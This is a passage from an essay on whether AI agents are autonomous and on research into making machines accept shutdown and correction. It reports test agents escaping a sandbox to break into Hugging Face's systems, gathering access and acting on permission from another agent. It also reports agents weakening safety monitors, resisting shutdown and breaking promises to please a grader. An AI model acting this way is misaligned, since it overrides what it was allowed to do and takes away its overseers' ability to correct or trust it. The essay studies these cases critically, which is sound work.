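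Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story of the eight-year-old heir, now works at METR. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. She did not take the new figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

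Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about five to 28. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means recent gains represent more progress than the same multiples did when horizons were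 a few minutes long.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results a computer can check, which much real work lacks. OpenAI has studied what happens when its own researchers give agents work. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), is subtitled "The jagged frontier", meaning that agents are good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. These are its main estimates, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

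| Research task | Period | Share that agents completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |

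OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, so the rise does not measure capability alone. The figures understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks not to give them.

In October, agents still needed help with, or failed at, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and about two thirds of the longer ones. Agents left alone with the code for serving models would fall short three times out of four. But in the 46% of cases that went well, nobody chose the agents' steps. A calculator can also be a tool without anyone choosing its steps, but an agent that finishes half a day's work by itself has more than "no autonomy", even if it cannot do so every time.

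### Deciding what to work on

Agents are worse at deciding what is worth doing. In November METR added much longer tasks to its tests, along with some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

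One likely reason is the way companies train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer immediately. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward because people may not know for a year whether it was good. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, describes the best agents' poor performance on such research as an unresolved bottleneck, though possibly not one that would delay fully automated research.

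OpenAI's records show a similar division of labour. In September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People also still set the research priorities and decided whether to train, pause or release a model. In November, OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

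The subgoals that caused the most alarm in 2026 were ones that agents chose without being asked. An agent can do this even if it is bad at choosing subgoals. One that has no idea which research matters may still decide that it needs a password or a faster computer, and try to get one.

### Did the agents do their job?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The day after the news broke, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, wrote about the incident in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He thought it supported the view that AI is a tool.

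Kaplan argues that computers have no intentions or goals apart from what people instruct them to do. Even a superintelligent AI, he writes, would just "sit there waiting for some input from us", and if it improved itself, it could only get better at carrying out the goals people had given it. When a system does something else, he calls that a "bug", a failure to carry out someone's intentions, rather than evidence that it has its own intentions. In the July test, OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the program to look for ways to break into software. Once the program was out, Kaplan writes, "It finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results". He concludes that if someone orders an AI to do something terrible, people are to blame.

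OpenAI reached a different conclusion five weeks later, after an investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and warns that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because "the task" can mean what the models were trying to achieve or what OpenAI wanted from the test. A student who steals the answers to an exam is still trying to pass it, and she still hands in her paper. Kaplan could fairly say that she finished the assigned task, and her teacher that she defeated its purpose, since the paper no longer shows what she knows. Neither would say that the teacher told her to steal the answers, which was her own choice.

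The investigation also found behaviour that fits Kaplan's account less well. Many agents already had a correct answer but kept working for days because they wrongly believed the test would not accept it without more work. Some stopped working on their own task and began collecting access and information that might help the group. One agent held back from an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent sent it permission. Kaplan's picture of a machine waiting for input "from us" does not cover that case, because the input came from another machine.

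Still, OpenAI's findings give Kaplan some support, because they show that how people set up a system can greatly change what it does. The company had run the test without many of the protections it gives the public. When it later put the model behind ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the model's tendency to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure during the same kind of test fell more than a hundredfold. Some agents also refused to join in, and one wrote in its reasoning that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical".

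### Means and ends

Other commentators on the incident also disagreed mainly about means. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, told Fortune that the model had followed the goal it was set "in the cleverest way it could think of". *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who said that as models become more autonomous they "often explicitly circumvent or break the rules". Both statements can be true, because an agent can break people's rules while pursuing the goal they gave it.

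Nolan describes a simpler case from May. OpenAI had told a different internal model to post its test results in a company chat channel. The model got round its restrictions and, without being told to, posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", made a similar point to Egan at the August conference in Las Vegas. "These models are not evil. They're amoral," he said, adding that they are "just trying to complete their goals" and didn't know they were cheating. OpenAI's report, published later that month, makes it hard to maintain that this was true of all of them. In its reasoning, one agent described an attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued, "Yet goal solution". Such notes may not reveal everything that goes on inside a model, but this one shows that the information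 about the rule was available to the agent and did not stop it.

Hinton expected "more and more complex intentions" as the systems get smarter, along with more ability to escape control. The July incident supports him if he meant more elaborate plans, since the agents divided up work and kept at it for days. It gives him little support if he meant that machines will come to want new things for their own sake, because the agents' plan was still aimed at passing a test.

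The agents that drifted towards helping the group come closest to being an exception. People sometimes turn a means into an end, as when someone saves for a house and becomes a miser who cannot bear to spend the money. An agent that kept collecting passwords long after they had stopped being useful would be doing much the same. But the group in July was still trying to solve the tests OpenAI had set, and one agent noted in its reasoning that "we've diverged" from the original challenge. This shows a subgoal crowding out a task, which is worrying but falls short of a new final goal.

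Earlier experiments do not provide a clear case either. Nolan describes tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models tried to disable oversight or deceived their developers. But the researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal, much as in the test Hinton cited. Ó hÉigeartaigh is more worried about a model that behaves like one of Cotra's Schemers, though he saw no sign of that in July.

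"Choosing final goals" is also a strange requirement, because LeCun's point about evolved drives implies that people hardly do it either. Training could likewise give an AI a goal that it did not choose and nobody told it to have. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that rewarding agents for success gives them goals at several levels: completing the task in front of them, repeating the kinds of action that worked before, and gaining capabilities that make them more successful in general.

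This points to a gap in Kaplan's argument. He contrasts goals that people give a machine with goals it forms independently, but a tendency to seek high scores whatever the consequences would come from training without anyone having asked for it. Kaplan could call this a bug, but it would be more serious than a calculator bug that only produces a wrong answer, because an agent with a faulty goal can make plans and respond to obstacles. If OpenAI's agents have this kind of fault, better instructions may reduce the damage without removing the fault.

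### What is left of the tool reply

The claim that AI has no autonomy is now partly false. AI agents choose their own steps over hours of work, and at least some choose subgoals that nobody asked for and their makers would have forbidden. That makes them agents rather than tools in the sense used here. Fei-Fei Li's remark at the same conference that "every tool is a double-edged sword" fits a person using AI to do harm better than it fits an AI breaking into a company its user never mentioned.

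The point about final goals still holds. No agent described here abandoned human purposes for goals of its own, and in every case somebody had started it on a task. The events of 2026 don't support the prediction that machines will spontaneously come to hate people or want power for its own sake.

But people can lose control of a system that never chooses its own final goal, as in Russell's thought experiment about the coffee robot. In July, people at OpenAI still set the goals and could end the tests, but for a time they did not know there was anything to stop. Some staff had noticed unusual activity in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem did not understand its significance. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems around 11 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected its agents with the intrusion the next day. It then cut off the model and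 paused some of its training. As Nolan points out, it would be a much more serious loss of control if people could no longer find or shut down a model.

In November, the state of California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped test environments, EconoTimes reported. If the state is right, the July intrusion was not an isolated event. OpenAI had also disclosed in an October report that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Whatever the agents were trying to do, such changes make it harder for people to know when to step in.

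The amount of work agents do adds to the difficulty. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, so researchers could not watch each step. Suppose an agent tries something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and better safeguards cut this to one in a million. A company whose agents do ten million tasks a day would still have ten dangerous attempts a day to catch, even if none of its agents had ambitions.

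Stopping agents altogether is possible, but their users would lose a lot. In a survey for the November report, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. When new security rules restricted work on one class of models in August, researchers moved much of the freed computing power to other models within a week.

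Kaplan is right that people are responsible for what they tell these systems to do and for running them without safeguards. But people can be responsible for something that has no goals and still lose control of it, as a camper may when the fire he left burning reaches the trees. An agent can also find ways around the barriers meant to contain it. Whether people keep control of an agent therefore depends less on where its final goals came from than on whether it will stop partway through a task when they tell it to.

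## Machines designed to defer

Unlike gorillas, people will choose how to train any machine that surpasses them, so they could try to build one that accepts their control. If they succeeded, the machine would be a real counterexample to the argument from precedent. It would be more capable than people at nearly everything, but they would set its goals and could switch it off, and it would accept this because of how it was designed.

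Yann LeCun would make machines defer to people by hardwiring submission, while Geoffrey Hinton would give them maternal instincts so that they care for people rather than obey them. Researchers at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, have asked whether a machine could have its own reason to let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from the problem of the coffee robot, which cannot fetch anything once someone has switched it off. They imagine a robot that is considering a single action, such as selling its owner's old car. The robot moves first and has three options:

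1. It can act at once and bypass the owner, for instance by disabling its off switch.
2. It can switch itself off.
3. It can tell her what it plans and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The robot wants whatever is best for its owner, but it isn't sure whether selling her car would be good for her. Suppose she knows, and will allow the sale only if it is. If the robot waits for her decision, only a good sale goes ahead. If it acts at once, a bad sale goes ahead too, and if it switches itself off, there is no sale at all. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the sale could be good or bad for her.

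This result depends on the robot being uncertain about what is best and on her decision being informative. If the robot already knew what was best, it could learn nothing from her decision. If the switch went off at random, the robot would have no reason to leave it working. Unlike the coffee robot, which treats a person reaching for the switch as an obstacle, this robot treats her as someone who may know that it is about to make a mistake.

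### When the person makes mistakes

Real people misjudge things, so a machine sometimes should not defer to them. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

A simple calculation shows how often the person can be wrong before the argument fails. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability *e*.

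- Switching off is worth 0.
- Acting is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.
- If the robot defers, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is therefore worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

When *p* is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, so deferring is the best choice if it beats acting. That requires 10*p* − 10*e* to be greater than 20*p* − 10, which means *e* must be below 1 − *p*. Since 1 − *p* is the chance that the robot would be wrong to act, the robot should defer as long as she makes mistakes less often than it would.

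| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Value of deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time | Deferring wins if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

A robot that is 60% sure should defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. In the second case, even a perfect judge adds just 0.1, so a slight delay could make asking her not worthwhile. This is a serious weakness because the reason to defer would fade as machines became more capable. They would probably get better at predicting what people want, while people's own judgement may not improve.

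If the machine's confidence is justified, the person benefits when it overrules her, though she is no longer in control. The danger is that a machine can be 99% sure and still be wrong, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct".

A machine has more reason to defer when a bad action would do more harm. If a bad action would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, a machine that is 99% sure its action is good should still defer to someone who errs almost half the time, because a 1% risk of that much harm outweighs the likely gain. But once the machine is 99.99% sure, the highest human error rate it should accept falls back to about 1%.

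Designers could try to keep the machine permanently unsure of what its owner wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated doubt makes a robot less useful, since it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that in their game the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and decide for itself.

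Later work has relaxed some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs it has and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the robot and the human see different things. For example, a robot that smells gas may have good reason to break a window even though its owner, who can't smell the gas, wants to switch it off.

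### Wrong models and wrong signs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a fallible person, uses them to work out what she wants, and then does what it thinks is best for her. They proved that such a robot can serve her better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

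A robot that uses a model of what a person cares about to decide whether to obey her can go wrong if the model leaves something out. If it has no concept of noise and she tells it not to vacuum at night, it cannot make sense of the order and may treat it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations erred towards obedience and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model that is too rich over one that is too simple. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it often can't, the robot should keep obeying.

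A programming mistake can do more damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine takes the risky option whatever anyone tells it, because it expects a gain either way. It loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 per case, which is more than the game's best payoff of 2.

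An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. In Carey's example, the faulty machine treats an instruction to shut down as information about what the person wants, but no such information would change what it does. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey, the person can order the safe option and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. That protection disappears if the machine can bypass the switch. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it.

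### Making deference a goal

The lack of any such incentive is part of what researchers call corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the word to a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. For a machine with a shutdown button, they list five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
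2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or get anyone else to.
4. It builds other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Any laptop meets the first three requirements. They are harder to meet for a machine capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown button or talking people out of using it. Penalising deception gives such a machine a reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. If designers instead reward shutdown, too small a reward will lead the machine to protect itself from the button, and too large a reward may lead it to behave alarmingly so that someone presses it.

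A more careful proposal, called utility indifference, gives the machine the same utility when the shutdown button is pressed as it would have expected otherwise. The machine therefore loses nothing by shutting down. But it also has no reason to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands, so it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that they do.

Indifference can also give a machine a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose a machine gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected gain is 5. Now suppose it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button stays unpressed only after heads, so the machine's expected gain with the button unpressed is 10. Its compensation for a press is therefore also 10, and the machine expects 10 however the coin lands. A machine with this goal would have itself shut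 down in all but the best outcomes. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements.

More recent proposals change the requirements or the goal. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) suggests giving the machine shutdown as its final goal, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off and do no further harm. The machine might manipulate people into shutting it down, though the paper argues that this problem is not so serious. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) would drop the ordinary goal and train a model to care only about helping the people in charge find and fix its flaws. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to turn the five requirements into a design principle that developers can test on current systems.

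*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) keeps the ordinary goal but changes how the machine scores its actions. In the paper's example, an AI crosses a grid to reach a target, passing a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. With an ordinary goal, it ignores the request. If its designers forbid that, it detours to press a button that blocks such requests. If they reward it for accepting shutdown requests, it goes back over the tile to try to trigger one.

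Hudson first lets the AI refuse shutdown requests without penalty, which removes any reason for the detour. If the AI accepts a request, it gets the score it would have earned by refusing, plus a small bonus. Its best plan is then to go straight to the target and shut down if anyone asks. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance, provided survival is not itself part of the goal. In a test with language models, just describing the altered goal in the prompt drastically reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

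The method does not discourage the AI from blocking requests in ways that involve no loss to itself, so people would have to ensure that disrupting their shutdown channel causes it at least a slight loss. A bigger difficulty is that the proof applies to a machine that already has the altered goal, and developers can't write a goal directly into a language model. They reward behaviour and then have to find out what the model has learned.

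### Do today's models defer?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as these papers suggest. His dog drops something disgusting when he tells it to, even though it would rather eat it. A machine might similarly prefer to carry on, but prefer to stop if someone asks. Thorstad also argues that many proposed solutions make machines less useful, so people should first establish how strongly machines resist shutdown.

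Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

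Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from confusion about which instruction took priority, and this supports Thorstad's scepticism. But a model may obey a clear instruction in a test either to serve people or because it has learned that obedience earns high marks. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards what people want.

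*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, while in the other's the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks to see whose preference each followed.

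They did this with four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that rewarded solving problems and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. When the conflict in the documents was among those three, the results changed much less during training.

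The model was also tested for honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents had described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
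|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also examined a different model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after another group gave it training that taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one question of coding style, changing what the model believed the grader wanted shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average before that training and by 86 points after it.

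The late version of o3 deferred, in a sense, to a grader that may be far simpler than itself. People could make it keep its promises by convincing it that the grader rewarded honesty. But this gives them control only while they decide what the grader rewards and the model believes it is being graded, so it would be a poor guarantee for work that nobody can check. The off-switch game assumes a machine whose goal is what is best for the person, whereas o3 seems to have learned a goal that usually coincided with that, much as humans evolved drives that usually coincided with reproductive success.

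The study followed only one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some of them. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that companies give their public models. That training may help, but Højmark and colleagues point out that it also uses graders, so a model that seeks graders' approval could pass it by learning what they reward.

### What would success look like to an ant?

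Suppose developers solved all this and built a superintelligence that sincerely tried to do what people wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what that would be like for the weaker party. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans, who each serve under a different arrangement.

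| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only jobs the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease wipes out colonies, and the humans have never studied disease |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies |
| Study in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
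| Only give the ants information | They can warn of predators but cannot explain infection |
| Use their knowledge, but only in actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They spread across the galaxy to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything | A council of humans argues about it and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

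If the humans do only what ants can understand, the ants die of a disease that humans could treat. In the last two memoirs, the humans protect the ants much better but also make every important decision. The council tries hard to defer to the ants, but it can't do so on space travel because they have no opinion about it.

The off-switch game has the same problem. If a person understands a proposal so poorly that her answer is no better than a coin toss, *e* is 50%. Deferring to her is then never better than both alternatives, so a machine that cared about her would have no reason to ask.

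Conitzer does not claim to cover every possible arrangement, and he acknowledges that ants did not create humans. He also thinks that many alignment researchers have a smaller gap in mind, in which people could still follow a machine's explanations with effort and help. People have language, science and other machines to advise them, so they may never be as lost as the ants. But he sees little reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well might require solving most of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that a machine could discover for itself.

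People could keep control by insisting on a veto over anything they did not understand, as a patient can refuse an operation that nobody has explained to her. They would have to accept missing out on some things that would help them, just as ants with the same rule would have turned down a useful antifungal.
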